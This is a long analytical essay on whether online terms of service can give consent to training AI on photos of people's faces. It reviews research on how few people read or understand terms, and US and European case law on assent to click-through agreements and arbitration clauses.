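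The objection has much less force when an assembly refuses the start-up's request, because a refusal takes nothing from Tom. It stops Ruth from licensing her self-portraits to that start-up, but laws often limit what people can sell in order to protect others, and she can still do as she likes with the portraits elsewhere. An assembly therefore looks better suited to setting limits than to granting permission. When it grants permission, it acts more like a small legislature, and the company would need some justification other than Tom's consent for training on his face.

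## Do people read and understand the terms they accept?

Defenders of click-through consent concede that hardly anyone reads the terms, and supporters of opt-in consent expect people to read and understand a short, separate request. Researchers have tested both claims, but seldom with a clause about training AI on faces.

### The network that wanted a kidney

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network with policies adapted from LinkedIn's. Students could skip the privacy policy when signing up, and 74 per cent did. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to give up their first-born child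 in exchange for the service, and another clause allowed their data to be shared with employers and the National Security Agency. About 93 per cent of students accepted the terms, and 98 per cent missed both clauses.

A few slow readers raised the averages, which therefore overstate how long most of the students spent on each document. The median was 14 seconds per document, enough time to read 50 or 60 words.

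Undergraduates may be unusually careless, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, recruited through a paid survey panel (*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, 2022). This time 77.6 per cent skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4 per cent accepted terms of service that required them to give NameDrop a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery.

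When the researchers asked about concerns, only four people mentioned the organ clause. The researchers infer that the other 496 probably missed it. That seems too strong, because 83 people rejected the terms, and some may have seen the clause without mentioning it, or taken it for a joke. The participants also thought they were reviewing a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little reason to be careful.

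Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch call the sign-up option a clickwrap, but it was closer to what courts call a sign-in wrap, since a notice beside it said that signing up meant agreeing to the privacy policy. The terms of service were closer to a scrollwrap because they appeared in full, with "I agree" and "I do not agree" at the bottom. The median time on that page was 32 seconds, enough to read about 125 of its 4,741 words. Even if a scrollwrap is the best proof that a company showed someone its terms, it is poor proof that the person read them.

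Of the 112 older participants who opened the privacy policy, 43 (38 per cent) refused it. Opening the policy may have led people to refuse it, or wary people may have been more likely to open it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because participants chose whether to open the policy.

The same participants overestimated how much they had read. They reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's spent 70 seconds on average. Surveys that ask people whether they read the terms therefore probably overstate how many do. Even so, 56 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and another 22 per cent said they sometimes do.

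### Shoppers with money at stake

People might take more care over terms when they are spending their own money and haven't been recruited to study a particular website. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) examined records of visits by 45,091 American households to the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. The households had agreed to let a research company record every page they opened.

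Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who had a licence agreement open for at least one second as a reader. Even by that standard, only 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers included a reader. Of the 3,534 people who started to pay, 6 were readers. The median time spent on an opened licence was 29 seconds, and the licences averaged 2,277 words. For the version published in 2014, the researchers used records of 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies, and again found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence.

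These records allow a test of the informed-minority argument, that a few readers protect everyone else. Suppose every reader would leave if the seller did not offer a better term. By the earlier arithmetic, a seller whose program costs nothing to copy gains from offering the term only if readers' share of customers exceeds the term's cost as a share of the price. Bakos and colleagues estimated that a year of maintenance and support, their example of a good term, costs about 20 per cent of the product's price. About one customer in five would have to read the licence for the seller to gain from offering it. The highest share they observed was 0.17 per cent, which for a program at the median price of $64 would justify a term costing the seller at most about 11 cents. In the earlier example of a photo service that earns $10 a year from each customer, that share of readers would deter a training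 clause only if the clause brought in less than about 2 cents per customer.

This study's main weakness here is that it left out companies that made customers click "I agree" during checkout. The data are also nearly twenty years old, and people may care more about their family photographs than about a licence for accounting software. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed software shoppers in the same way and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it, which partly addresses the first problem.

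She also found that people who read a licence were as likely to buy when it was one-sided as when it was fair. This counts against the informed-minority argument, which depends on readers refusing to buy when the terms are one-sided. But there were few readers to compare, so this result is less certain than the finding that hardly anyone reads licences.

Customers could learn about bad terms from other people, but Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 consumer and technology sites and found that almost nobody looked up licence terms there. A company may still fear bad publicity, even if its customers don't research licences while shopping. Photobucket now promises never to train on users' pictures, after press coverage and a lawsuit over its earlier plan. Whether either caused the change is unclear, but both are more likely explanations than people reading the original Terms.

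### What reading everything would take

Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, collected the terms of service of 13 platforms between May and December 2025. The shortest were Mastodon's, at 2,088 words, and the longest were Reddit's, at 7,503. An average adult reads about 238 words a minute silently, so the time in minutes for a document of *w* words is:

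t = w / 238

Someone who uses Instagram (3,296 words), TikTok (7,497), WhatsApp (5,320) and YouTube (3,923) would have 20,036 words to read, which would take about 84 minutes. All 13 documents total 65,133 words, which would take a little over four and a half hours.

Spending 84 minutes on four services that a person may use for a decade is not unreasonable, but the figure leaves out the privacy policies, where companies often put their wording about training. Most people also read legal prose more slowly than a magazine. Users would have to reread the documents whenever the companies changed them, and they still couldn't negotiate any of the clauses.

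The language is difficult too. Social Media Lab's *I Have Read and Agreed to the Terms…* reports that in March 2024 the terms and privacy policies of all nine platforms it checked required college-level comprehension. Kang and McCosker reached a similar conclusion with seven readability formulas. These formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, and their results can differ widely. YouTube's terms score at a middle-school level on one formula and well into college level on another.

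Kang and McCosker also counted vague expressions, which made up from 2.9 per cent of the words in Pinterest's terms to 7.2 per cent in LinkedIn's. This measure is rough because their list includes "may", which can be clear, as in "you may opt out". They did not test any users, so their results show how much work it takes to read the documents but not how much people understand.

Ibdah, Lachtar and colleagues (2021), in *Why Should I Read the Privacy Policy, I Just Need the Service*, showed 655 participants privacy policies from popular websites and tested whether they understood them. Only 18.4 per cent reported difficulty understanding such policies, but 55 per cent did not understand the content. Participants had a fair idea of what could happen if a company collected their name or password, but much less idea of what could happen if it collected their location. The consequences of AI training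 would probably be even harder to foresee, because they depend on a product that may not exist yet.

If most people who misunderstand a policy think they understand it, asking them to confirm that they "have read and understood" it doesn't show whether they do. A company would learn more by asking them one question about the policy that they could get wrong, as Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose.

### Do simpler notices help?

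Writing shorter and clearer notices, the obvious remedy, had little or no effect when Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested it in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*.

University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an online survey that claimed to support research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases and asked people about their risky sexual behaviour. Before answering, each person saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. One version followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font, and another followed none. A control group saw a blank screen.

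The notice said that the researchers would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. Clearer versions of the notice did not improve people's understanding of their rights or make them disclose less. People who were given the policy were satisfied with it, and the control group, which was given no policy, was also satisfied.

Ben-Shahar had published the view that privacy disclosures are useless, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before they collected their data, which makes it harder to suspect them of fitting the analysis to the result. The study's setting may still have favoured his view. People who think they are helping medical research may trust the researchers whatever the notice says, and participants had decided to take the survey before they saw it. The notice also gave them information but required no decision about it. A question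 such as "May we sell your answers?" might have produced a very different response.

Evidence from Britain is more encouraging. The government commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team (2019) to run six online experiments on how companies present their terms. In its guide for businesses, the team concluded that presentation can make "a real difference" to whether consumers open and understand the terms. The team's literature review for the experiments, *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), lists promising techniques, including telling people how long the terms take to read, summary tables, explanations at the moment they become relevant, and comics.

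The two results can be reconciled. The Behavioural Insights Team notes in its technical report that, across earlier research, the share of people who opened terms or privacy policies ranged from less than 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. A company could therefore raise the usual figure many times over and still leave four-fifths of its users uninformed. That improvement would be worthwhile for a cancellation policy, but it would be a weak basis for treating everyone's click as permission to train AI models on their faces.

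Shortening the text and putting it on the screen may do more. In a 2013 experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80 per cent of 64 people ticked a consent box without opening the linked policy. Other participants were shown the policy, which was 451 words long, and spent close to a minute on it. At an ordinary reading speed, that is long enough to read about half the text. The students who opened NameDrop's privacy policy spent long enough to read about 4 per cent of it. The experiment was small, and participants may not have been reading the whole time the policy was in front of them. But the results suggest that people will give a notice perhaps a minute at most, so a company that wants to be understood should mention the training first and leave out the rest.

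### What people think they have allowed

Even reading a notice closely may not change what people believe they agreed to. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) showed Americans short excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Google and Yahoo. Each person saw, at random, either vague wording or an explicit description of the practice. Courts had found some of the vague wording insufficient to notify customers.

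One excerpt concerned Facebook's use of facial recognition, so this study is the closest thing to a test of a face-training clause. The sample was 1,441 people, weighted to match the census, according to the University of Chicago Law School. The explicit wording made no measurable difference compared with the vague version. Even after reading the vague version, many participants thought they had allowed practices they considered highly intrusive.

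Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the words of a policy, while ordinary people rely on experience and assume that a big company has obtained the right to do whatever it is known to do. If that is correct, a user's belief that she agreed to something is poor evidence that the company told her about it, because she may have inferred her agreement from the company's behaviour.

Despite this result, wording may matter in other cases. Many Facebook users had probably seen the site recognise their friends, so they learned little from the explicit policy. Clear wording might have much more effect on someone learning for the first time that a storage company wants to train an image generator. The participants were also interpreting policies for a survey, not deciding whether to accept them.

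### What an unread agreement is worth

Most legal theorists think that a person who agrees because of a serious lie has not consented. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) found across more than two dozen scenarios that laypeople commonly said the deceived person had consented, although some lies affected their judgments more than others.

In four studies reported in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers described sellers who lied about a product to customers. The customers then signed a contract that contradicted the lie, without reading it. Lay respondents, unlike those with legal training, thought the customers had consented and that courts would enforce the contract as written.

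So unread terms can still affect people after a dispute begins. If Ruth discovers the training clause a year later, she may blame only herself and never find out whether the clause was enforceable. A company could benefit from a clause that would fail in court because few customers would challenge it.

In the five short studies in Wilkinson-Ryan's *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, people judged imaginary transactions. They tended to regard consent to fine print as compromised, but still blamed the consumer who had given it when something went wrong. According to the abstract, which Public Citizen reprints, most people see consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, yet hold consumers strictly to both.

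These studies could lend some support to click-through consent. Ordinary people seem to share the objective theory's view that a signature counts whatever the signer knew. But they apply it even where the seller lied, which hardly any contract lawyer would accept. In everyday speech, "she consented" may mean little more than "she said yes", which doesn't settle whether a company may fairly rely on her answer. The respondents were also judging strangers in stories, and might have been less strict about their own photographs.

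Asking for consent in writing may mislead people. Sommers and Bohns (2026), in *Forms of Commitment*, compared written with spoken consent in three experiments. They argue that a consent form makes people think of contracts and of ideas that do not apply to consent. This would matter particularly under the GDPR, which lets people withdraw consent, because someone who thinks she has signed a contract may not realise that she can. A button reading "Yes, for now" might describe her position more accurately than "I agree", though nobody seems to have tried it.

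### AI services' terms defeat careful readers

Pandit and colleagues examined the Terms of six AI services. This was a harder test of reading than NameDrop, because the readers were researchers who knew what they were looking for. Two members of a four-person team separately searched each service's Terms for answers to 59 questions, then compared their findings.

The readers initially differed on 86 of the 354 answers for the six services, or about a quarter. In 57 of these cases, only one reader had recorded any information, because the other had missed it or one of them had misread it. In the other 29, the two had recorded different information. A colleague with experience of legal terms then went back through the documents with each pair until they agreed.

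Some of these differences may reflect the questions more than the Terms, but their number also varied by service. The readers differed on 24 answers for Microsoft's Copilot and only 2 for Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. Mistral was the only company that put its terms in a single document. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page, and Google's terms mixed rules for Gemini with rules for its other products. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that structure may matter as much as vocabulary.

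The researchers found that in November 2025, Anthropic's terms allowed the company to train on a conversation if the user rated one of Claude's answers with a thumbs up or down, even if she had opted out of training. This would surprise a user who had read the setting, understood it and switched it off.

### Do users know about training, and do they want it?

Soon after Meta began training AI in Europe, the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany on behalf of noyb. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that about 73 per cent had heard of Meta's plan, but only 7 per cent wanted the company to use their personal data for AI training.

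Many of those who knew had apparently learned from the news. Only 40 per cent of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email. People aged 16 to 30 were the least likely to remember Meta telling them, at 21 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of those over 60.

noyb had a strong interest in these results. It was considering a class action against Meta, and its legal argument depends partly on what users expected. That does not make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about what they measure. People who do not positively want something may be indifferent to it, so the survey does not show that 93 per cent would have refused. Forgetting an email is also different from never having seen it. noyb then applied the German figure to the whole European Union to estimate that 68 million people had never heard of the plan.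 Germany had a court case and a vocal regulator, so people elsewhere may have known less.

The awareness figures are more useful than the 7 per cent because they bear on the Cologne court's prediction that Meta's opt-out would probably work. Three-fifths of users could not remember the notice a few months later, which casts doubt on that prediction. Anyone who learned of the plan from the survey was too late to keep their pictures out of the first round of training.

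In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) offered people extra money for their Facebook profile data to test whether those who ignore such notices simply don't care about privacy. He concluded that neither indifference nor ignorance fully explains why people who say they value privacy give so much of it away. Many participants in the study by Ibdah and colleagues distrusted the companies and doubted that opting out would achieve anything, but were not prepared to give up the services. For such people, ignoring the terms may be a reasonable response to having no good alternative.

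### An experiment with a real photo service

The evidence that people do not read long Terms is very strong, and it holds for students, older adults and paying customers. There is much less evidence on short, separate requests, and none of these experiments asked anyone to permit training on pictures of faces. A photo service could learn a lot by running experiments with its new customers.

The service would show each customer one of three sign-up screens, chosen at random. The first would put the training clause in the linked Terms, as is usual now. The second would add a sentence about training beside the sign-up button. The third would ask a separate question about training, with neither answer preselected and storage free whichever answer the customer gave. Within each group, half the customers would see a vague phrase such as "improving our AI", and half would read that the company wanted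 to use the faces in their photographs to train a program that makes pictures of people.

A week later, before training on anything, the service would ask customers what they had allowed and whether deleting a photograph would undo the training. It would then explain the plan properly and ask everyone to decide again, still with no default. The most important figure would be the share of people counted as agreeing who now said no. If that share were 30 per cent for the first screen and 20 per cent for the second, the service would need about 300 such people in each group to have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

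If almost everyone on the first screen confirmed, defenders of click-through consent could fairly say that the unread clause had covered few people who objected to it. If a third refused, the company would know it had been about to train on many people's pictures against their wishes. Refusals from people who had said yes to the separate question would be more troubling for supporters of opt-in consent, because they would suggest that some people click yes carelessly even when the request is clear.

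The service could also ask customers to pass the question on to the friends in their pictures. Comparing the answers would show how often a customer says yes when a friend says no.

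## When courts hold users to online terms

American courts can hold users to terms they never read. They ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed that there were terms, and whether the user then did something that unambiguously showed acceptance. The company has to prove both. Since hardly anyone opens the documents, the answer usually depends on the design of the screen, and appeal judges now examine details such as font sizes and button labels.

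### From Netscape to Freedom Financial

*Specht v. Netscape* (2002), one of the founding cases on online terms, began as a privacy complaint. People who had downloaded a free program alleged that it secretly reported their downloads to Netscape. Netscape argued that the program's licence required them to arbitrate. They had clicked a "Download" button, but the reference to the licence was on the next screen, visible only if they scrolled down. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that they had not agreed to the licence.

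The link was much easier to find in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). Kevin Nguyen had ordered two discounted tablets from the bookseller's website, and the company cancelled the order. Every page linked to the Terms, and at checkout the link was close to the buttons he pressed. The Ninth Circuit still refused to enforce the Terms, because the site gave him no notice that buying the tablets meant accepting them.

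*Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) set out the two-part test that the Ninth Circuit now uses. The websites displayed "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" in tiny grey type, near buttons with labels such as "This is correct, Continue!" The type was barely legible, so users had no reasonably conspicuous notice. The sentence also did not explain that pressing the button would count as agreeing. The court suggested the wording "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions."

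Judges also consider the kind of transaction. Someone opening an account has more reason to expect terms than someone buying a pair of socks, because the relationship will continue. This helps a photo service enforce its terms, since its customers expect it to keep their pictures for years.

But the test establishes only that Ruth had notice of a document. The company doesn't have to mention any particular clause on the screen, so a sign-up page could easily pass without containing the word "training".

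### ClassPass, screen by screen

Katherine Chabolla bought a ClassPass trial in January 2020, at $39 for the first month and $79 for each month after. The company stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms and resumed a little over a year later. She sued over the renewed charges, and ClassPass invoked the arbitration clause in its Terms. To sign up, she had gone through a landing page, which did not mention the Terms, and three more screens.

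The first of these screens asked for her email address. It had a "Continue" button below that, then a button for signing up with Facebook, and then, in the smallest type on the page, a sentence explaining that clicking either button meant agreeing to the Terms. No other screen explained what a click would do. The Ninth Circuit found the sentence too easy to miss, because someone signing up by email would press "Continue" and have no reason to look below the Facebook button.

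The next screen asked for her name and put the sentence directly above the button, where it was harder to overlook. But the sentence referred to "signing up" and the button said "Continue", so it was unclear which click would sign her up.

On the payment screen, the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button marked "Redeem now". The majority thought this left the button's meaning unclear, especially given a nearby question about whether the user had received a gift card. ClassPass argued that anyone who went through all the screens would understand what they were doing. The majority replied that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one", and noted that ClassPass had advertised "no commitments" on the site.

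Judge Jay Bybee dissented and included screenshots in his opinion. He counted 107 words on the email screen, 18 of them in the sentence about the Terms, and saw no clutter that would obscure that sentence. He thought the screens were about as clear as the Ticketmaster and running-shoe shop screens the court had recently approved. He reasoned that by the time Chabolla had typed in her card number, all she had left to do was sign up and pay.

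Bybee argues convincingly that Chabolla knew she was buying a subscription, but it is less clear that she knew she was also accepting a separate document. That difference would matter more if the document allowed a company to train AI models on her photographs, though it may seem fussy when the document deals with gym credits.

### A judge who disagreed with his own ruling

Two months later, a different Ninth Circuit panel decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). JustAnswer charges people a few dollars to ask an expert a question. Under its Terms, paying also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Several customers sued, and the company asked the court to send them to arbitration.

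JustAnswer had redesigned its payment page over the years, and Tasha Davis and Kristie Nelson saw different versions, neither of which gave adequate notice. Davis saw small grey text on a grey background, some distance from the button. The text Nelson saw had more legible colours, but it was still small and not next to the button.

Three other customers saw a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, beside a sentence beginning "I agree", and only had to press "Connect now". The sentence did not say what act would count as agreement, so the judges did not decide whether it was conspicuous enough. They added that the result might have been different if the customers had ticked the box themselves. In *Planet49*, the European case about a lottery, judges also refused to treat a company's own tick as the user's choice, although they applied privacy law, not contract law.

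Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion and a separate one arguing that the rule it applied was wrong. He argued that under the traditional objective theory of assent, a company doesn't have to tell users in advance what their conduct will mean. He noted that in a 2023 case against the payments company Klarna, the Second Circuit had accepted a sentence beginning "I agree", with no explanation about clicking, and he wanted the Ninth Circuit to do the same.

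Nelson is probably right about contract history. The explicit rule is still useful, because a company can comply with it by adding three or four words, and courts then have less need to guess what users understood. But Ruth learns from those words only that she is accepting some Terms, so the rule does little to make users more aware of a training clause.

### The same company wins

In April 2026, ClassPass won *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC* in the Northern District of California. Lindsey Blackburn had sued because the credits she bought expired before she could use them, and the company again asked for arbitration. Judge William Orrick found that she had accepted the Terms. She had opened an account through Facebook in 2019, claimed a free trial six days later, and reactivated her membership in 2023.

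| Screen | Sentence about the Terms | Button | Did the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassPass, 2020, email | "By clicking 'Sign up with Facebook' or 'Continue,' I agree…" | "Continue" | No, too easy to miss |
| ClassPass, 2020, name | "By signing up you agree…" | "Continue" | No, wording and button did not match |
| ClassPass, 2020, payment | "I agree…" | "Redeem now" | No, effect of clicking unclear |
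| JustAnswer, later version | "I agree…", beside a ticked box | "Connect now" | No, effect of clicking unclear |
| ClassPass, 2019, account | "If you sign up through Facebook, you agree…" | "Continue with Facebook" | Yes |
| ClassPass, 2023, reactivation | "By clicking the button below, I agree…" | "Buy with G Pay" or "Pay with card" | Yes |

Orrick distinguished Chabolla's case on two main grounds. The 2019 screen was headed "Sign Up", so Blackburn could tell what she was doing, and she had created an account, which suggested a lasting relationship. Blackburn objected that the 2023 sentence referred to "the button" when there were two, but Orrick answered that she could press only one of them.

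*Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares this area of law to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose rules change during play. It notes that Judge Orrick never cited *Godun* and relied on consumers' expectations without any evidence of them.

The two results are easier to reconcile than that suggests, at least for the 2023 reactivation screen, which explained what pressing the button would do, almost in the words that *Berman* had recommended. The 2019 account screen is harder to defend because its sentence about the Terms came after the button, as on Chabolla's email screen, and used the words "sign up" when the button was labeled "Continue". Orrick also called assent "something of a nonissue" once the notice was conspicuous, which is hard to reconcile with *Godun*, where three customers won on assent alone.

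All these screens predate the 2025 rulings. A company designing one now can easily avoid most of the uncertainty by using an unticked box with a plain sentence beside it.

### Two emails, two results

Companies often change their Terms after people have signed up, and usually announce the changes by email. Two Ninth Circuit panels considered such emails in 2026, both in unpublished decisions that do not bind later panels.

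Tile sells small trackers that people attach to keys and bags. The plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit's *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026) alleged that stalkers had used the trackers to follow them. In October 2023, Tile had emailed all its account holders about new Terms with a revised arbitration clause. According to the email, anyone who used Tile's apps on or after 26 November would agree to the new Terms by doing so.

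Melissa Broad found the email in her spam folder when she looked for it in January 2024. Another plaintiff, Jane Doe, never knew about it. In March 2024, Doe downloaded Tile's app to search for her alleged stalker's tracker. The court held that both women had accepted the new Terms by using the app.

The judges reasoned that people who register with an email address should expect updates there, and that Tile's message was clear and had an obvious link. They thought Tile could have done more, such as showing users a pop-up when they next opened the app. This counted against the company but did not outweigh the other factors. The judges did not rely on the fact that Broad eventually saw the email, because Tile had forfeited that argument in the lower court. Sending a clear message to the right address was therefore enough, even if it went to spam.

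*Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, also on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the court for weighing these factors against each other, apparently for the first time, and for ignoring what Tile's earlier Terms said about amendments. It also raises the question of what would happen if the email address no longer worked. The court did say that a mass email would not always be enough.

Quoting a 2021 California decision, the court acknowledged that there is "very little empirical evidence" about what internet users expect, so it focused on what the company could have done. That is a sensible way to allocate the burden, but the judges still had to assume that users should expect contract changes by email. The available evidence gives that assumption little support, since most Facebook users in noyb's German survey did not remember Meta's email about AI training.

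Five months later, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026). Thermo Fisher, which makes laboratory equipment, had sent Scott Rickes four emails in 2019 about an arbitration agreement. Employees had 45 days to opt out. Rickes did not opt out, kept working there, and later sued for age discrimination. The company's records did not show that he had opened any of the emails, and he said he had never seen the agreement. The court held that staying silent and continuing to work there did not amount to assent.

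Apparently neither Doe nor Rickes had read anything, so reading can't explain the difference between their cases. Tile's email specified an act, opening the app, and Doe did it, whereas Thermo Fisher treated the absence of an objection as agreement. This distinction matters in contract law, but it would probably have meant little to Doe, who did not know that opening the app had any legal effect.

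Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*, note that courts are often stricter about assent to arbitration in employment cases than in consumer ones. They still advise retailers to use a checkbox and record each customer's click, because proof that an email arrived may not be enough to show assent.

If Ruth's photo service emails her new Terms and she leaves her pictures where they are, her position is much like Rickes's, but if she opens the app to look at them, it is closer to Doe's. The two decisions therefore seem to make permission to train on her photographs depend, at least for the contract, on whether she has looked at them lately, which would be a strange result.

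### Agreeing to a forum

In all eight of these cases, from *Specht* to *Rickes*, the company wanted to move the dispute to arbitration. The judges were deciding who would hear each complaint, not whether Netscape had spied on anyone or ClassPass had overcharged people.

Courts have also held users to online terms in lawsuits over face scanning. Vernita Miracle-Pond opened a Shutterfly account in August 2014 by tapping "Accept" on a screen that also offered "Decline" and a button for viewing the Terms. Those Terms allowed Shutterfly to change them by posting a new version. In May 2015 it posted one that required arbitration. She later ordered products four times, and by the end of 2018 she had uploaded nearly 300 photographs.

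In 2019 Miracle-Pond and Samantha Paraf sued Shutterfly under BIPA, the Illinois biometric law, alleging that it extracted face templates from pictures to tag the people in them. In *Miracle-Pond v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (2020), Judge Mary Rowland of the Northern District of Illinois found that the clickwrap agreement was valid. She held that Miracle-Pond had agreed in advance to later changes and had accepted the arbitration clause by continuing to use the service, even though Shutterfly had only posted the clause on its website.

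Rowland did not decide whether tapping "Accept" gave Shutterfly permission to scan anyone's face. She put Shutterfly's motion to dismiss on hold until the arbitration was over. Paraf had no Shutterfly account, so the company's arbitration clause did not apply to her, but she had to wait as well because Rowland stayed the litigation. Tom could also have to wait for Ruth's arbitration to end, even though her contract does not bind him.

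Instagram users alleged that Facebook, which owned the app, had taken biometric data from their pictures. Facebook called the claim meritless and denied using face recognition to identify people on Instagram, according to Law Street Media's *BIPA Complainants' Claims Compelled to Arbitration in Instagram Facial Imagery Capture Suit*. The Northern District of California did not test that denial, because it sent the users to arbitration in *Whalen v. Facebook, Inc* (2022).

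The court relied on a notice that appeared at the top of users' activity feeds in November 2020. It filled about a third of the screen and stated that continuing to use the app meant accepting the updated terms. Both plaintiffs, one of them a child, first testified that they had not seen the notice, then that they could not remember whether they had. The judge concluded from Facebook's records that they had closed it by pressing the "X". He counted this as interacting with the notice, although people usually press an "X" to dismiss something.

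*Flora v. Prisma Labs* came closest to the subject of AI training. Prisma's app, Lensa, became popular in late 2022 for turning selfies into "magic avatars", such as anime characters. Five users sued under BIPA. According to a summary of the case by Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, they alleged that Prisma extracted the geometry of their faces and trained its model on it. They also alleged that the privacy policy described this vaguely, without using the words "biometric" or "facial geometry".

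No court resolved that dispute. The plaintiffs accepted that they had agreed to Lensa's Terms and argued instead that the arbitration clause was unfair. In August 2023, the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Flora v. Prisma Labs, Inc* (2023), mainly because users could have opted out of arbitration by writing to Prisma within 30 days. The judge thought people would feel freer to opt out with a photo app than with an employer. That is true of users who know they can opt out, but someone who never opened the Terms would not know.

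Lensa's clause required confidential arbitration in Santa Clara County, California, so if an arbitrator ruled on consent, the public might never learn the result. In *Purchase v. FaceApp Inc*, the Southern District of Illinois also ordered arbitration of a BIPA suit against a face-editing app.

Arbitration clauses can reduce how much a company stands to lose. The clauses in Lensa's and Shutterfly's Terms barred class actions. In the earlier example, a company owed $100 million for negligently scanning 100,000 people in Illinois. If only 50 of them pursued individual arbitration and each won $1,000, the company would owe $50,000 plus fees. Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, which can be expensive for the company, but they first have to find and sign up clients.

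A company's own terms can also prevent it from forcing a dispute into arbitration. Vimeo's terms for its video app Magisto required arbitration but exempted claims arising from "invasion of privacy", according to Carlton Fields' *Court Denies Vimeo's Motion to Compel Arbitration of Purported Class Action Claims*. When a user sued, alleging that the app scanned faces, the judge in *Acaley v. Vimeo, Inc* refused to send him to arbitration.

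These rulings have some bearing on training. If Ruth accepted the Terms, she presumably accepted the training clause along with the arbitration clause, and a company would argue this. But a federal statute favours arbitration and limits how states can restrict it. A training clause has no such protection, so a court could enforce the arbitration clause and still strike out the training clause.

### Consent as a defence

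When a privacy claim stays in court, the company may argue that the user consented to what it did. Judges then have to consider what the company disclosed as well as whether the user clicked to agree.

*Calhoun v. Google* (2024) is the leading recent example from the Ninth Circuit. The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser but had chosen not to synchronise it with their Google accounts. Chrome's privacy notice indicated that it would not send their personal information to Google unless they turned synchronisation on. The plaintiffs alleged that Google collected their browsing data anyway. Google relied on its general privacy policy, which described the collection in broad terms.

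The trial judge ruled for Google, largely because the collection worked in much the same way in other browsers, so the general policy applied. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user reading the disclosures would think they were consenting to this particular collection. An ordinary user cannot be expected to know which data flows are specific to Chrome. Google also had to prove consent, because it raised consent as a defence.

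Under the contract test, courts consider whether a reasonable user would have noticed the Terms, whereas under *Calhoun* they consider what she would have understood if she had read them. So Ruth could lose on the first test and win on the second. A well-designed checkbox might bind her to an arbitration clause she never saw. But if the only relevant wording was "we use your content to improve our services", the company would struggle to show that a reasonable reader would take this as permission to train an image generator on faces. It would struggle even more if it had promised on the upload page that her pictures were private.

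The *Calhoun* test still assumes a user who reads the terms, and very few do. It makes companies write more clearly but leaves users no better informed. Surveys may also help users less than one would hope, since many people in Strahilevitz and Kugler's study thought that even vague wording allowed intrusive practices. A company whose practice is already well known could use similar evidence to argue that users understood what they had agreed to.

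The defence can also make it harder for users to sue together. In 2025 the trial judge in *Calhoun* refused to certify a class because Google could argue that some users had known about the collection from other sources and impliedly agreed to it, which would require looking at individual users' knowledge.

For face templates in Illinois, a reasonable user's understanding is not enough, because BIPA requires a written release.

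### Unfair and surprising terms in Europe

European consumer law gives less weight to the act of agreeing. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to her detriment. A court can strike out such a term even if she ticked the box, and the rest of the contract usually remains binding. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes some that force consumers into arbitration, so European companies are much less likely to keep a privacy dispute out of court with a click.

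American judges can strike out unconscionable terms too, but they usually require some unfairness in how the company obtained agreement as well as in the term itself. The Lensa users failed to show the first kind of unfairness, so the judge never considered whether the arbitration terms were too harsh.

Germany also has a rule, section 305c of its Civil Code, that keeps a standard clause out of a contract if the clause is so unusual that the customer had no reason to expect it. The rule is close to Llewellyn's idea of blanket assent, and much the same arguments would apply to a training clause if Ruth had opened her account in Germany. The company would have a better chance of enforcing the clause if it had put it on the sign-up screen.

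## Can new terms cover photos uploaded for another purpose?

Ruth opened her account to store her pictures and share them with people she chose. If the company holding them decides years later to train on them, it can argue that her original Terms already allowed this. Old licences are often broad, but general wording is weak evidence that anyone had training in mind. South Korea's regulator, for example, rejected "new service development" as permission to train a chatbot. A company that can't rely on its old Terms has to change them, and then show that the change covers pictures it already holds.

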